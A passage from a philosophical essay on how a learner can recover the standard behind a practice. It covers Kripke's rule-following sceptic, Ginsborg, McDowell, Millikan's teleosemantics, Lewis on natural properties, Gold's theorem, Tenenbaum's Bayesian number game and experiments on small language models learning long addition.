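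Ginsborg includes the sense of appropriateness to explain how a child could acquire a concept by practising. If a child needed the concept green before she could sort green things into a box, she could not acquire it by sorting them. But if sorting them involved only a parrot's disposition, it is hard to see how it would help her understand what green things have in common. A child who feels that the green spoon belongs in the box and the blue one doesn't has more than a parrot's disposition, but she doesn't need to have the concept already.

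Ginsborg answers Kripke by adding this sense of appropriateness to Jones's disposition to give the sum. If Jones forgets to carry and says 68 + 57 is 115, she has made a mistake, because 115 is not the answer she was disposed to regard as appropriate. This account would be circular if finding an answer appropriate meant judging other answers to be errors, but Ginsborg says it doesn't. The child who says "42" may think another child who says "43" is just saying a number at random.

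This explains occasional mistakes better than systematic ones. Smith, who always forgets to carry, presumably thinks 28 is an appropriate answer to 19 + 19. In this paper, Ginsborg assumes that dispositionalists can deal with people who are disposed to make mistakes. She also discusses an abnormal child who finds "43" as natural after "40" as most children find "42". We might suspect that this child has as good a claim to be right as the others. Ginsborg replies that 42 is plainly appropriate and 43 is not, and that the mere possibility of someone with a different intuition does not undermine ours, even if no neutral principle could settle the disagreement.

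That reply is unlikely to satisfy a sceptic, who wants to know what entitles us to the intuition. But Ginsborg's account, unlike the others, explains why a few corrections can teach a child to count by twos. The child and her teachers already tend to continue the series in the same way. Ginsborg thinks no amount of training, short of telling the child explicitly what to say, could get a normal child to go on from "40" with "43".

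### McDowell's refusal to explain norms in other terms

Wittgenstein said that when he has run out of justifications for following a rule as he does, he has "reached bedrock", and is inclined to say that this is simply what he does. On one reading, there are only people at bedrock making noises and reacting to each other's noises, and norms somehow result. In "Wittgenstein on Following a Rule", John McDowell argued that this description leaves out the norms it was supposed to explain. If we describe what people do without mentioning norms, we can say that someone who answers "5" when the rest answer "125" differs from them, but not that the person is mistaken. Like Blackburn, McDowell did not think that adding more people would supply the missing norms.

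He concluded that the norms must already be there at bedrock. A walker who turns right at a signpost without thinking about it is going by the signpost, which is neither interpreting it nor merely moving by reflex. The custom of using signposts in which she grew up makes this possible. We can describe that custom only in normative terms, such as "going by" a sign and "misreading" it.

McDowell's view makes it hard to understand how anyone enters a custom. Thornton (2021), in *Bootstrapping conceptual normativity?*, points out that people who refuse to reduce meaning to anything else have trouble explaining how a child acquires her first concepts. If they appeal to what she could already do without concepts, they risk reducing concepts to those earlier abilities. Ginsborg's account is supposed to avoid this problem, because the child's sense of what fits is normative but does not require her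 to have concepts or grasp rules. However, *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* argues that her position must turn into either a full refusal to reduce meaning or ordinary dispositionalism, and that it gives us no reason to prefer it to McDowell's. As a reply to Kripke, Ginsborg's account may well be no better than McDowell's, since both end by insisting on something that the sceptic doubts. But it does describe the stage that McDowell leaves obscure, when a learner has started to take part in a practice but does not yet understand it.

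### Whether patterns of correction can be gerrymandered

The sceptic's argument about sums also applies to corrections. Suppose the stranger has seen several chess players object when an opponent moved a bishop like a rook, but none of the games lasted more than 150 moves. Their objections fit the real rule and the gerrymandered rule, on which bishops move like rooks after move 150, equally well. Brandom himself uses this argument against defining correctness by the regular pattern of rewards and punishments, since a pattern of punishments is no easier to identify than a pattern of moves.

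He and McDowell would say that the problem arises only if we describe the players' objections as mere noises and gestures. If a player is objecting that bishops do not move like that, his objection already has a definite content, which settles what bishops may do on move 151. This may be a good answer to the constitutive question, but it does not help the stranger much. She can tell that the player is objecting to something, but she still has to work out what.

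Ginsborg's appeal to human nature helps the stranger more. If she and the players share a tendency to continue a pattern in the same way, she will probably never think of the rule that changes after 150 moves, and if she did, she would be right to ignore it. But she would then be excluding the rule because of how human beings learn, not because of the corrections she saw.

Corrections can help an observer of chess games identify slips. Without them, she can't tell whether the beginners who castle out of check every evening are breaking a rule or following one. If an experienced player stops them, she has evidence that the move is illegal. If the same player lets an *en passant* capture pass without comment, she has evidence that this rare move is allowed. In both cases, the reaction supports the opposite conclusion from the one the move's frequency suggests. Corrections therefore partly solve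 the problem of mistakes in the record, but they do little to solve the problem of gerrymandered rules.

### Whether a whole community can correct wrongly

If corrections determined what was correct, then a community whose members all agreed in their corrections could not be wrong. The British philosopher Crispin Wright once accepted something close to this. He thought that an individual can fall short of the community's standard, but that there is no further standard for the community as a whole to meet. McDowell objected that this abandons the ordinary idea that things can be a certain way whether or not we would all agree that they are. Brandom added that only individuals correct people, so it is a fiction to speak of a community doing so. Each individual can distinguish what is correct from what people take to be correct, even if everyone else disagrees with her.

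Someone who wants to base standards on corrections can reply that people also correct their corrections. In Blackburn's example, everybody forgets to carry. In a village like this, the teacher scolds any child who says that 19 + 19 is 38, but the villagers can still count. If they put 19 apples and 19 pears in a heap, count 38 pieces of fruit and apologise to the child, they were wrong by a standard they already accepted. An observer who had attended only the arithmetic lessons would have learned the wrong rule. To learn the right one, she also needed to see what the villagers did when counting and adding gave different results.

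Peregrin describes another way people react to each other's corrections. He thinks that rules of inference rest on speakers' tendencies to reject bad arguments, and eventually to dismiss as incompetent anyone who refuses to reject them. So a person can go wrong by letting an error pass as well as by making one. But in the village everyone lets the same error pass, so nobody would dismiss anyone for doing so.

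Conventional practices raise a further difficulty. Suppose that everyone in an isolated chess club castles out of check and objects if a newcomer calls it illegal. If they would say "we've been playing it wrong" on reading the official laws of chess, they seem to have been making a mistake. If they would shrug and carry on, they have a house rule. But if nobody ever shows them the laws, the difference between a mistake and a house rule consists only in what they would do if someone did. This brings back the dispositionalist's problem of specifying good conditions, because they might also give up a legal move if a confident visitor showed them a forged rule book.

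In other practices, whether a shared way of doing something is a mistake may not depend on what people accept, or would accept. Cooks who all open the oven door too early may scold any apprentice who leaves it shut, and blame the eggs when their soufflés collapse. A newcomer who studied their corrections carefully would learn exactly what the cooks require of one another, but she would have to look at the soufflés to learn how to bake one.

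## The view that the purpose of a practice sets its standard

The cooks want their soufflés to rise, so those who open the oven door too early are making a mistake. This suggests that the purpose of a practice determines which performances are correct, and that a learner could judge a performance by whether it achieves that purpose. But if a cook's purpose is a thought, such as "make it rise", the sceptic can reinterpret it, as he reinterpreted Jones's instructions for counting.

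Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, accepts that any purpose we put into words or images would need interpreting. She concludes that our most basic purposes must be ones we do not represent to ourselves, and she thinks they are biological. A heart's purpose is to pump blood rather than to make a noise, because only the pumping helped earlier animals survive and so helps explain why animals have hearts now. Similarly, an animal has the purpose of following a rule if its ancestors' conformity to that rule explains why the mechanism behind the behaviour survived and spread.

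### The hoverfly's rule

Millikan's main example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts after passing females. He does not fly straight at a female, but turns so as to intercept her further along her path. Females are all about the same size, so he first sees them at about the same distance, roughly 70 centimetres, and they cruise at about 8 metres per second. Since he also accelerates at a steady rate, geometry dictates the turn he must make to meet her:

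turn = angle of her image on his retina − 1/10 of the image's angular velocity (in degrees per second) ± 180°

If her image is 60° off centre and moving at 100° per second, the rule gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, a turn of 130° in the opposite direction. The biologists Collett and Land found that male hoverflies conform to this rule. They are very unlikely to calculate with an inner statement of it. A male's nerves and muscles produce the turn, and he inherited them because such turns brought his ancestors to females.

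A hoverfly can also fail to follow the rule. A blind hoverfly has no disposition to make these turns, but making them is still one of his biological purposes, just as a diseased heart is still for pumping. If the wind blows a hoverfly round to the correct angle, he has conformed to the rule only by accident. Hoverflies are also disposed to squash when people tread on them, but squashing is not one of their purposes. Millikan can therefore distinguish what an animal is disposed to do from what would be correct, which was the dispositionalists' main difficulty. She could say that Smith, who always forgets to carry, is adding badly if his training gave him the purpose of adding.

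The male hoverfly makes his turns in order to follow a second rule, roughly "if you see a female, catch it". He often fails at this even when he turns perfectly, because he also chases pebbles and distant birds. The male housefly follows the same rule about females by tracking the female instead of plotting an interception course. An observer who compared only their movements would probably think the two insects were doing different things.

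### Improving on every example

People do not inherit the ability to sharpen a drill bit, so Millikan needs to explain how learned behaviour can have a purpose. She describes a rat that eats soap, falls ill and then avoids the taste of soap. Avoiding soap is now one of its biological purposes, even if no rat has ever eaten soap before, because the mechanism that produced the aversion evolved to keep rats away from poison. A circus poodle's balancing on a bicycle also has a purpose, because the poodle learned the trick with the same general abilities that its ancestors used to get food. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), several philosophers who explain meaning by functions also count individual learning or the spread of ideas through a culture as forms of selection. On this broader view, a craft technique has a function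 if people kept using it because of what it achieved.

Suppose everyone in a workshop sharpens drill bits with one cutting edge slightly longer than the other, which makes the holes too wide. An apprentice who copies them will do the same. But if she measures the holes and tries grinding the edges to equal length, she will discover how to make better bits than any she has seen.

Millikan argues that a mechanism's purposes include only what helped it to survive. On this view, uneven grinding is not the workshop's standard, even though it has survived there. Millikan imagines that all normal hoverflies have a blind spot for images moving at certain speeds, and do nothing when a female's image falls within it. Doing nothing would still not be part of their rule, because it never helped a hoverfly to breed. Similarly, the workshop kept sharpening its bits because sharp bits cut well, and the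 uneven edges did not help them cut.

Results are imperfect evidence of whether someone has followed a rule correctly. Millikan notes that someone who knows how to sharpen a bit may still fail because her hands are cold, the grindstone is unfamiliar or someone bumps her elbow, so the apprentice can't conclude much from one bad hole. She may also misidentify the cause of a result. If an infection caused the rat's illness, the rat will avoid soap for no good reason, and a rat that came to avoid corn in this way might starve. Millikan says that it would still be fulfilling a biological purpose by refusing the corn. Following a learned rule therefore doesn't guarantee good results, and an observer who judged the rat only by its health would miss the rule it was following.

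### Goods internal to a practice

The apprentice also has to know which results matter. If the workshop pays her for each bit she sharpens, grinding them quickly and badly might count as success. The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre describes a similar case in *After Virtue*. He imagines using candy to get a clever seven-year-old to play chess when the child wants candy badly but has no desire to learn the game. As long as the child cares only about the candy, it has every reason to cheat if it can do so undetected. MacIntyre hopes the child will eventually want to excel at chess, and cheating would then defeat the child's own aim.

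Candy is an *external good*, like money and prestige, because one can always get it another way. One can get *internal goods* only through chess or something like it. *Missing the point?* (2026), a University of Edinburgh blog post about student cheating, gives the examples of a certain tactical awareness and strategic imagination. For portrait painting, MacIntyre counts both excellent portraits and the life of a painter as internal goods.

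In *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), MacIntyre defines a practice as a complex, cooperative activity in which people achieve internal goods by trying to meet its standards of excellence. Architecture and farming are practices by this definition, but bricklaying and planting turnips are not. He would presumably regard sharpening drill bits as a skill within a larger practice, such as engineering.

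He adds that practitioners gradually extend their conception of the goods they pursue. A hoverfly can't discover a better purpose than catching females, but a painter may produce a portrait that changes what other painters are trying to do. Someone who judged that portrait only by the purposes of earlier ones might think it a failure. Internal goods are also harder for a newcomer to recognise than a hole of the right size, which anyone can measure. *Missing the point?* notes that learning a practice requires submitting to its standards, often under the guidance of more experienced people. A newcomer may need this training before she can tell an excellent portrait from a flattering one.

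### Several purposes in one history

The best-known objection to Millikan's approach concerns a frog that shoots out its tongue when a small, dark object, often a fly, moves across its visual field. Jerry Fodor argued that the frog's evolutionary history supports both the claim that this mechanism is for catching flies and the claim that it is for catching small, dark, moving things. If the frog snaps at a pellet from an air gun, it has made a mistake according to the first claim but not the second.

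Bergman (2021) explains in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* that such descriptions form a chain. The frog responds to small, dark things in order to catch flies, and catches flies in order to get food. Millikan thinks the frog's signal means food, because the mechanism that moves its tongue does its job only when there is food to catch. Karen Neander thinks it means a small, dark, moving thing, because a frog's visual system can't respond to nutritional value, so natural selection could not have favoured it for doing so. She also finds it odd to say that a frog is in error when its visual system is working as it should.

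Millikan and Neander each have trouble justifying where they stop on the chain. Neander asked why Millikan's hoverfly should be pursuing a female, rather than a fertile female whom no bat is about to eat, since only females who lived to lay eggs contributed to the next generation. Millikan replied that nothing reaching the animal's senses carries such specific information. Neander's critics ask why her frog should represent a small, dark thing rather than the pattern of light on its retina. Bergman thinks there may be no single correct answer, just as there may be no exact height at which a person becomes tall. He points out that philosophers disagree about which answer a good theory should give for the frog.

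This view seems reasonable for many crafts. The apprentice grinds the edges evenly to drill accurate holes, and drills accurate holes to make parts that fit. Usually these aims agree. But if the workshop starts using a harder metal, the usual way of grinding may no longer produce accurate holes. She can then see whether the others keep grinding as before or change their method to get a better hole. This would not always settle the question, but she has only a few plausible purposes to consider, whereas the sceptic could produce gerrymandered rules indefinitely.

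### Cases that nobody has met before

Those rules are still a problem if past success is supposed to determine the standard for new cases. Suppose that no female hoverfly has ever approached at an angle that made her image move at 500 to 510 degrees per second. Every successful chase then also fits what Millikan calls the *quoverfly* rule, which is to do nothing at those speeds and make the usual turn at all others.

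Millikan replies that conforming to the quoverfly rule does not explain why hoverflies caught females. Dropping the rule's exception does not weaken the explanation of their success. In her comparison, a coat keeps her warm because it is fur-lined, and adding that it is red explains nothing further. One could also say that the clause about numbers below 57 in the definition of quus does not help explain why adding has been useful.

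She acknowledges that this reply assumes a real difference between natural properties and artificial ones like grue, which a determined sceptic would question. She also doesn't explain in detail how arithmetic lessons lead people to mean plus, which she regards as a matter for psychologists. Her reply is still a serious answer to the constitutive question, because she can explain why a rule applies to cases that have never come up.

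Appealing to a practice's purpose is less helpful to a learner who has to guess. *The Evolution of Simple Rule-Following* (Barrett, 2013) discusses an experiment in which Bond and colleagues arranged seven colours in a secret order. They showed jays pairs of neighbouring colours and gave them food for pecking the higher one. Later, they occasionally showed the birds pairs that were not neighbours. Pinyon jays chose the higher colour 86 per cent of the time, and scrub-jays 77 per cent. But Barrett points out that the birds' earlier rewards implied nothing about the new pairs. The experimenters could have rewarded the opposite choice, so the birds succeeded partly because they already tended to expect a consistent order.

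Barrett concludes that applying an old rule in a new context is always risky, and that only further experience can show whether it works there. In crafts, a learner can often get that experience. The apprentice can sharpen a bit for an unfamiliar metal and see how well it cuts. She can't try every case in advance, though, and in some practices, such as building bridges, failed experiments are very expensive.

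### Conventions that would have worked equally well

Many practices could have had different rules and served their purposes just as well. Barrett describes a simple game in which a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver, who sees only the signal, chooses an action. If the action suits the state, both become more likely to repeat what they did. The signals mean nothing at first, but in many versions of the game the players develop a working code. With two states and two signals, either pairing would work, so an outsider who knew only that the players wanted to coordinate could not tell which code they had adopted.

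A defender of the purpose view can reply that the history of the players' established code explains why one signal is correct for a given state, since sending that signal has led to success and sending the other has not. This seems right, but the sender's success depends on how the receiver responds. A newcomer could not learn the code from the purpose alone, and would have to observe those responses or take part.

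The legal moves of chess are even harder to learn from results. MacIntyre calls a means *internal* to an end if one can't adequately describe the end without describing the means. One can describe a hole of the right size without mentioning how the drill was sharpened. But checkmate is an attack on the king that no legal move can escape, so the stranger could not recognise it without knowing which moves are legal.

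### What participants care about

A practice may also have survived for reasons its participants don't know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Paul Pietroski's imaginary creatures, the *kimu*. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise or red flowers. The mutation spreads only because the climb keeps them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. We would naturally say that the kimu are looking for something red, but a theory based on what helped them survive seems to imply that their brain state is about safety from predators.

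Rituals raise the same difficulty. Suppose a village has kept up a ceremony for centuries because it helps neighbours settle their quarrels, while the participants care only about honouring their ancestors. One year they perform every step properly and go home quarrelling. The ceremony has failed to serve the function that explains its survival, but the participants would not think they had performed it incorrectly.

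Millikan would resist separating people's own purposes from biological ones. She argues that ordinary human intentions are a kind of biological purpose, because the mechanisms that produce them evolved to do so. She could therefore count honouring the ancestors as a purpose too. But an observer would then have to decide which purpose sets the standard for the ceremony, and could not work that out from the ceremony's history of survival.

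A practice's history can also suggest a purpose it no longer has. Penguins' flippers are not for flying, although natural selection once favoured their ancestors' forelimbs for flight. Some philosophers therefore attribute functions only on the basis of recent selection. Someone studying the ceremony would similarly need to know why people have continued it in recent times, which may have little to do with why they started it.

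The purpose view therefore works best for practices such as toolmaking, archery and baking, where participants want a result that an outsider can recognise without knowing the rules. It explains how a learner could do better than her teachers. But it is much less useful for explaining how someone learns the grammar of a language or the steps of a ceremony. Even in crafts, a learner can use results only if she sees them in time. The apprentice can drill a hole and measure it within minutes of sharpening the bit, but a forester who plants oaks may die before anyone knows whether she spaced them well.

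## The view that limits on the learner make the standard recoverable

An apprentice forester has to learn how to space oaks mainly from examples, and countless rules fit any set of examples. She may notice that the older foresters plant their oaks nine metres apart. It will probably never occur to her that the rule could be nine metres until 2050 and three metres after that. Some philosophers and psychologists think examples single out a standard only for a learner who, like her, does not take every rule seriously. *Prior limits* are whatever narrows the standards a learner considers before or apart from the record, including built-in biases, teaching and memory.

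A learner with strong enough limits will always settle on some rule, but she also needs a reason to think it is the right one.

### Natural and unnatural rules

The philosopher David Lewis argued in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that gerrymandered rules are worse candidates than ordinary ones, whoever is considering them. He distinguished more *natural* properties from less natural ones. Things that share a natural property, such as having the same electric charge, really resemble each other, while things that share an unnatural one may not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* contrasts being electrically charged with the less natural property of being electrically charged and not part of a fish. Lewis thought that the more natural a property is, the more *eligible* it is to be what somebody means, wants or intends.

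Lewis thought the correct interpretation of a person has to do well on something like eligibility as well as on fit, because people's behaviour fits too many interpretations. Suppose Jones looks both ways before crossing the road. She may want a long life. Or, to adapt an example of Lewis's, she may want a long life unless she was born on a Monday, in which case she wants to live for an even number of weeks. If she was born on a Tuesday, both desires give her the same reason to look. Lewis argued that a perverse interpretation can fit all of a person's behaviour, because one odd belief or desire can compensate for another.

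This led Lewis to defend the obvious reply to Kripke's sceptic, that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big and quadding means doing something different. This difference makes quadding a little less natural than adding, so if nothing about Jones favours either rule, she intends addition by default. She could intend to quadd, but only if something about her favoured it, such as a decision to do so to tease philosophers. She can also intend to add without being disposed to add numbers of every length. Lewis points out that a student who intends to add may respond to a long enough sum by putting his homework aside and complaining that it is too hard.

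On Lewis's view, the sceptic can't reinterpret "natural" as he reinterpreted "count", because the preference for natural properties applies even if nobody states it or thinks of it, so there is no instruction to reinterpret. Lewis's argument for the preference was that our words have fairly definite meanings, and that he had no idea how they could if every property were equally eligible. This gives anyone who accepts that words have definite meanings a reason to think that plus is a better candidate than quus, but it won't persuade someone who doubts it.

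Lewis was answering the constitutive question. He held that being natural is part of what qualifies a property to be the content of a thought, and he denied that people's interests explain why natural properties turn up in our thoughts. A learner could still use his idea by presuming that the people she is watching follow fairly natural rules.

A learner who assumed that the more natural standard was the correct one would sometimes be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists being a cappuccino among the less natural properties, along with being grue, yet waiters can easily mean cappuccino. Chess players observe the *en passant* capture, a highly unnatural exception to the way pawns capture, because somebody taught it to them or they read about it. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* argues that the formula "meaning = use plus naturalness" is only a fallible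 heuristic, and not Lewis's theory. A learner should probably treat it as a heuristic too.

### Simplicity

Kripke thought that simplicity can't answer the sceptic, though most people would probably say that plus is a better guess than quus because it is simpler. One problem he saw is that a Martian might find quus simpler. The more basic problem is that simplicity can only help us choose between hypotheses if there is a fact for one of them to be right about. Physicists, for example, rely partly on simplicity to choose between theories about electrons because they can't observe electrons directly. A being who could see all the facts would not need to. But according to the sceptic, even that being would find no fact about whether Jones meant plus or quus.

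This is a good objection to the idea that simplicity *makes* it true that Jones meant plus. But if something else makes it true, such as Jones's dispositions, her training or the eligibility of addition, the objection doesn't prevent an observer from using simplicity as evidence that she meant plus.

The observer would face a different difficulty, because the simplicity of a rule depends on the language she states it in. A language might have no words for "diagonally" and "straight" but have the word *blant*, which means diagonally up to move 150 and straight thereafter, and *strant*, which means straight up to move 150 and diagonally thereafter. Its speakers could state the gerrymandered rule for bishops briefly, as "bishops move blant". To state the real rule, they would have to say that bishops move blant up to move 150 and strant thereafter.

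Lewis showed that the same trick can make any theory as simple as one likes. One invents a predicate F that applies to things only in worlds where the theory is true, and replaces the theory with "everything is F". He proposed comparing theories only after stating their basic principles in words for perfectly natural properties. If he was right, a preference for simple rules depends on a preference for natural properties, and so is not an alternative to it.

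Computer scientists often measure the complexity of a rule by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Switching from one programming language to another provably changes this length by at most a fixed amount, which is the same for every rule. A learner with enough data can therefore ignore the choice of language. But the fixed amount may be large, so someone who had watched only a few dozen chess games might reach different conclusions about bishops depending on the language used.

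A learner who wants to understand people could use a human language. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) describes a computer model that expresses its candidate concepts in natural language, even when the problem has nothing to do with language. The paper's reasons are that natural language can express a great many human concepts and steers the model towards natural generalisations. Such a model will probably share many human biases about which rules are worth considering, which helps if the task is to work out what humans are doing.

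### Gold's theorem

In 1967, the computer scientist E. Mark Gold proved that for certain classes of languages, no learner could learn every language in the class from correct examples alone, even with unlimited time. Johnson (2004) sets out the short proof in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*. The proof treats a language as just a set of permitted sentences, so the same reasoning applies to other practices.

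Imagine that people in a certain region greet visitors by ringing a bell. In some villages, custom allows any number of strokes up to a limit, which varies from village to village. In others there is no limit. Call the set of permitted rings L₁ where the limit is one stroke, L₂ where it is two, and so on, and L∞ where there is no limit. Each set contains the one before:

L₁ ⊂ L₂ ⊂ L₃ ⊂ …

and L∞ contains every ring in any of them. The stranger visits a village and hears an endless series of rings. None of them is a slip, and every permitted number of strokes turns up sooner or later. After each ring, she guesses the custom. She succeeds if from some point on she guesses correctly and never changes her mind. She doesn't have to know that she has reached that point.

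However she makes her guesses, there is a village whose custom she can't learn. Suppose the villagers are mischievous. They ring once, over and over, until she guesses that the limit is one. Then they include rings of two strokes until she guesses that the limit is two, then rings of three, and so on. At some stage she may never make the expected guess, perhaps because she has already decided that there is no limit. The villagers then never go any higher. If they have reached four strokes, for example, she hears exactly what she would hear in a village with a limit of four, and she fails to learn its custom. If she instead makes the expected guess at every stage, she eventually hears rings of every length, as she would in a village without a limit, but she keeps changing her guess forever and so never learns that village's custom.

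The same argument applies to any class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language, because the mischievous speakers can introduce its sentences one at a time.

The theorem applies to every learner, whatever her biases and however good her memory. Johnson criticises several writers who took it to be about an unbiased learner that tests every possible grammar. A bias can determine which customs the stranger learns, but no bias lets her learn them all. If she always guesses the lowest limit that fits what she has heard, she will learn the custom of every village that has a limit, but never the custom of a village without one. If she assumes that there is no limit, she will be wrong in every village that has one.

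The difficulty arises when smaller languages nest inside a larger one, not from the number or complexity of the languages. Johnson notes that a learner could easily master an infinite class of languages if no two of them shared a sentence, since one sentence would identify the language. He describes a similar worry about a child learning English who comes to think that it also permits sentences like "Kicked Mary the boy". Every correct English sentence she heard would fit her more permissive grammar, so correct examples would never show her that she was wrong. Many people have taken this as evidence that children are born knowing something about grammar, though Johnson thinks it is a different problem from the one Gold's theorem raises.

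Gold made the learner's task easier by assuming that she hears no mistakes and never runs out of evidence. Barman and colleagues add that results about learning in the limit assume that words keep the same meaning as the evidence grows, which Kripke's sceptic disputes. Even if we ignore the sceptic, a learner who has only correct examples must rule out some standards to learn others.

### What makes learning possible after all

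Negative examples would be enough. If the villagers sometimes ring too many times and someone objects, the stranger can assume that there is no limit until she hears an objection, then set the limit just below the shortest ring that has drawn one. *Language identification in the limit*, an encyclopedia article on Gold's work, describes a similar strategy. The stranger's strategy works because she considers only one kind of custom and because the villagers eventually object to every length of ring that their custom forbids. Few real learners get so much correction. According to Johnson, people often think that children learning their first language get no information about which sentences are ungrammatical.

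Alternatively, the stranger may know something about which customs are possible. In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out which classes of languages a learner can learn from correct examples alone. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys this line of research. For a class to be learnable, every language in it must have a *tell-tale*, a finite set of its sentences that does not fit inside any smaller language in the class. A smaller language is one that permits only some of the same sentences. Once a learner has heard the tell-tale, she can guess that language, knowing that no smaller one in the class fits the examples. If the learner has to be a computer program, it must also have a way of listing the tell-tales.

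A ring of three strokes is a tell-tale for the custom with a limit of three, since every more restrictive custom forbids it. The custom without a limit has no tell-tale, because any finite collection of rings is also allowed in some village with a high enough limit. But suppose the stranger knows that no village has a limit above ten. A ring of eleven strokes then shows that there is no limit, and she can learn the custom of any village she visits.

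A third possibility is to assume that nobody is trying to mislead her. In Gold's proof, the villagers choose their rings by watching what she guesses. Real villagers would presumably ring the bell much as they always do. If one ring in ten exceeds ten strokes in villages without a limit, the probability that none of a hundred rings would exceed ten is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. After hearing a hundred such rings, she would have good reason to think there was a limit, even though nobody had objected to anything. In 1969, James Horning used assumptions of this sort to show that a learner could identify grammars from a large class using correct sentences alone. He assumed that each grammar produces its sentences with fixed probabilities, and that the learner starts by assigning a probability to each grammar.

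Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi extended this approach in 2007 to every language that a computer could generate. As *One Model for the Learning of Language* (2017) explains, they assumed that a child hears a random sample of the sentences her parents' grammar produces, instead of the worst possible selection. Their learner prefers whichever hypothesis allows the shortest description of the sentences so far. This result does not refute Gold. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) points out that they allowed more languages but restricted how the examples could arise, since some computable random process has to generate them. The same paper adds that their result does not make learning all these languages feasible. No computer program can always find the shortest description of its data, so their learner is an ideal that nobody could build.

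Treating a move's absence as evidence that it is illegal is also risky, because some legal moves, such as the *en passant* capture, are rare. When a pawn reaches the far side of the board, the player may turn it into a bishop, but almost everyone chooses a queen, so the stranger could watch a thousand games without seeing anyone choose a bishop.

### Sixteen, eight, two and sixty-four

There is no limit on how many examples Gold's learner may need, but people often generalise confidently from three or four. Tenenbaum studied this in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* with a number game, in which eight people imagined a computer program that accepts some numbers and rejects others. He showed them a few randomly chosen numbers that the program accepted, and asked how likely it was to accept each of 30 others. When the only example was 16, people gave most numbers fairly similar ratings,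 though they thought 8 a bit more likely than 9, and 17 more likely than 87. When the examples were 16, 8, 2 and 64, they were nearly certain that the program accepted only powers of two. When the examples were 16, 23, 19 and 20, they expected it to accept other numbers of about that size.

Tenenbaum explained these judgements with a Bayesian model. The learner starts with a *prior probability* for each rule. She multiplies it by the *likelihood*, which is the probability of getting these examples if the rule is correct, and compares the results. If a rule accepts k numbers and each example is equally likely to be any of them, the likelihood of n examples is (1/k)ⁿ. The fewer numbers a rule accepts, the better it explains examples that fit it. For the numbers from 1 to 100, the calculation gives:

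| Rule | Numbers it accepts | Probability of 16, 8, 2, 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 |
| Powers of two, counting 1 | 7 | 1 in 2,401 |
| Powers of two except 4 and 32 | 5 | 1 in 625 |
| Only 2, 8, 16 and 64 | 4 | 1 in 256 |

The examples favour powers of two over even numbers by (50/7)⁴, or about 2,600 to 1. This seems right, because a program that accepts any even number would be very unlikely to produce four powers of two by chance. But the same reasoning favours the gerrymandered rule that accepts only these four numbers over powers of two, by (7/4)⁴, or about 9 to 1. The learner will prefer powers of two only if it gives that rule a prior probability more than about nine times that of the gerrymandered rule.

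Tenenbaum left such rules out of his model because he considered them psychologically implausible. The 5,083 rules he included were all either mathematical properties, such as being a square or a multiple of ten, or ranges of consecutive numbers. He chose these two kinds because they had emerged from earlier studies in which people judged how similar the digits 0 to 9 are. With these limits, the model accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation in people's answers. It did even better at matching people's answers when they learned made-up words for objects. After one example of a "blicket", people cautiously extended the word to similar things, but after seeing three dalmatians they took it to mean dalmatians.

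A learner without such limits would learn little from the number game. Suppose she gives the same prior probability to every possible set of numbers from 1 to 100. Each set that contains the four examples and 32 but not 33 has a counterpart that differs only in containing 33 instead of 32. The two sets have equal priors and, because they are the same size, equal likelihoods. She must therefore think the program is exactly as likely to accept 33 as 32. She knows that it accepts 2, 8, 16 and 64, but she has no reason to prefer any other number to the rest.

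Instead of excluding gerrymandered rules, she can give them a low prior probability and still learn one when the evidence is strong enough. After sixteen random examples that included only 2, 8, 16 and 64, the likelihoods would favour the four-number rule over powers of two by about 7,700 to 1, and she could reasonably start to believe it. Tenenbaum's model could never learn that rule, because it is not on the model's list. The model also permanently rules out any rule that a single example breaks, so one slip, such as a 15 among the powers of two, would eliminate the correct answer.

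### Adding numbers longer than any in the examples

Barman and colleagues studied how much a built-in bias helps a computer extend a rule. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on 50,000 addition problems with numbers of up to 20 digits. These examples fit both addition and any rule that differs from it only for numbers of 21 or more digits. They then tested the model on new problems, counting an answer as correct only if every digit was right. It got 76 per cent right when the numbers had up to 20 digits, and none when they had 21 or more.

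They also trained the model with a *positional scaffold*, which labels each digit with its place in the number, so that units line up with units and tens with tens. The results were much better:

| Length of the numbers | Without the scaffold | With the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 digits | 76% | 92% |
| 21 or 22 digits | 0% | 73% |
| 23 or 24 digits | 0% | 34% |

The scaffold contains no instructions for adding or carrying. Barman and colleagues argue that it biases how the learner extends the examples, and that this bias accounts for most of the result. The experiment supports the idea that the right limits help, though 34 per cent is far from mastery of addition.

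It is less clear that the model without the scaffold had learned a different rule. Longer problems test both whether a model can add and whether it can keep track of long numerals, and Barman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully separate the two. In another experiment, they gave a larger model, Qwen3-32B, an explicit procedure for adding column by column, but its accuracy still fell from 90 per cent on five-digit numbers to 39 per cent on 35-digit numbers. A model may therefore fail on long sums because it carries out the procedure badly rather than because it has inferred the wrong one. The models they trained were also small. The largest, Lucie-7B, scored 99 per cent on numbers of up to 30 digits and 2 per cent on numbers of 33 or 34. We can infer little from these results about much larger systems, or about systems that can use a calculator.

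### Whether the learner finds the standard or only her own bias

The scaffold helped because its designers already knew how to add. They knew that the columns matter, so they biased the model towards lining them up. A different bias might have made the model's answers worse. One might therefore suspect that a biased learner merely imposes its bias on the record instead of discovering the standard.

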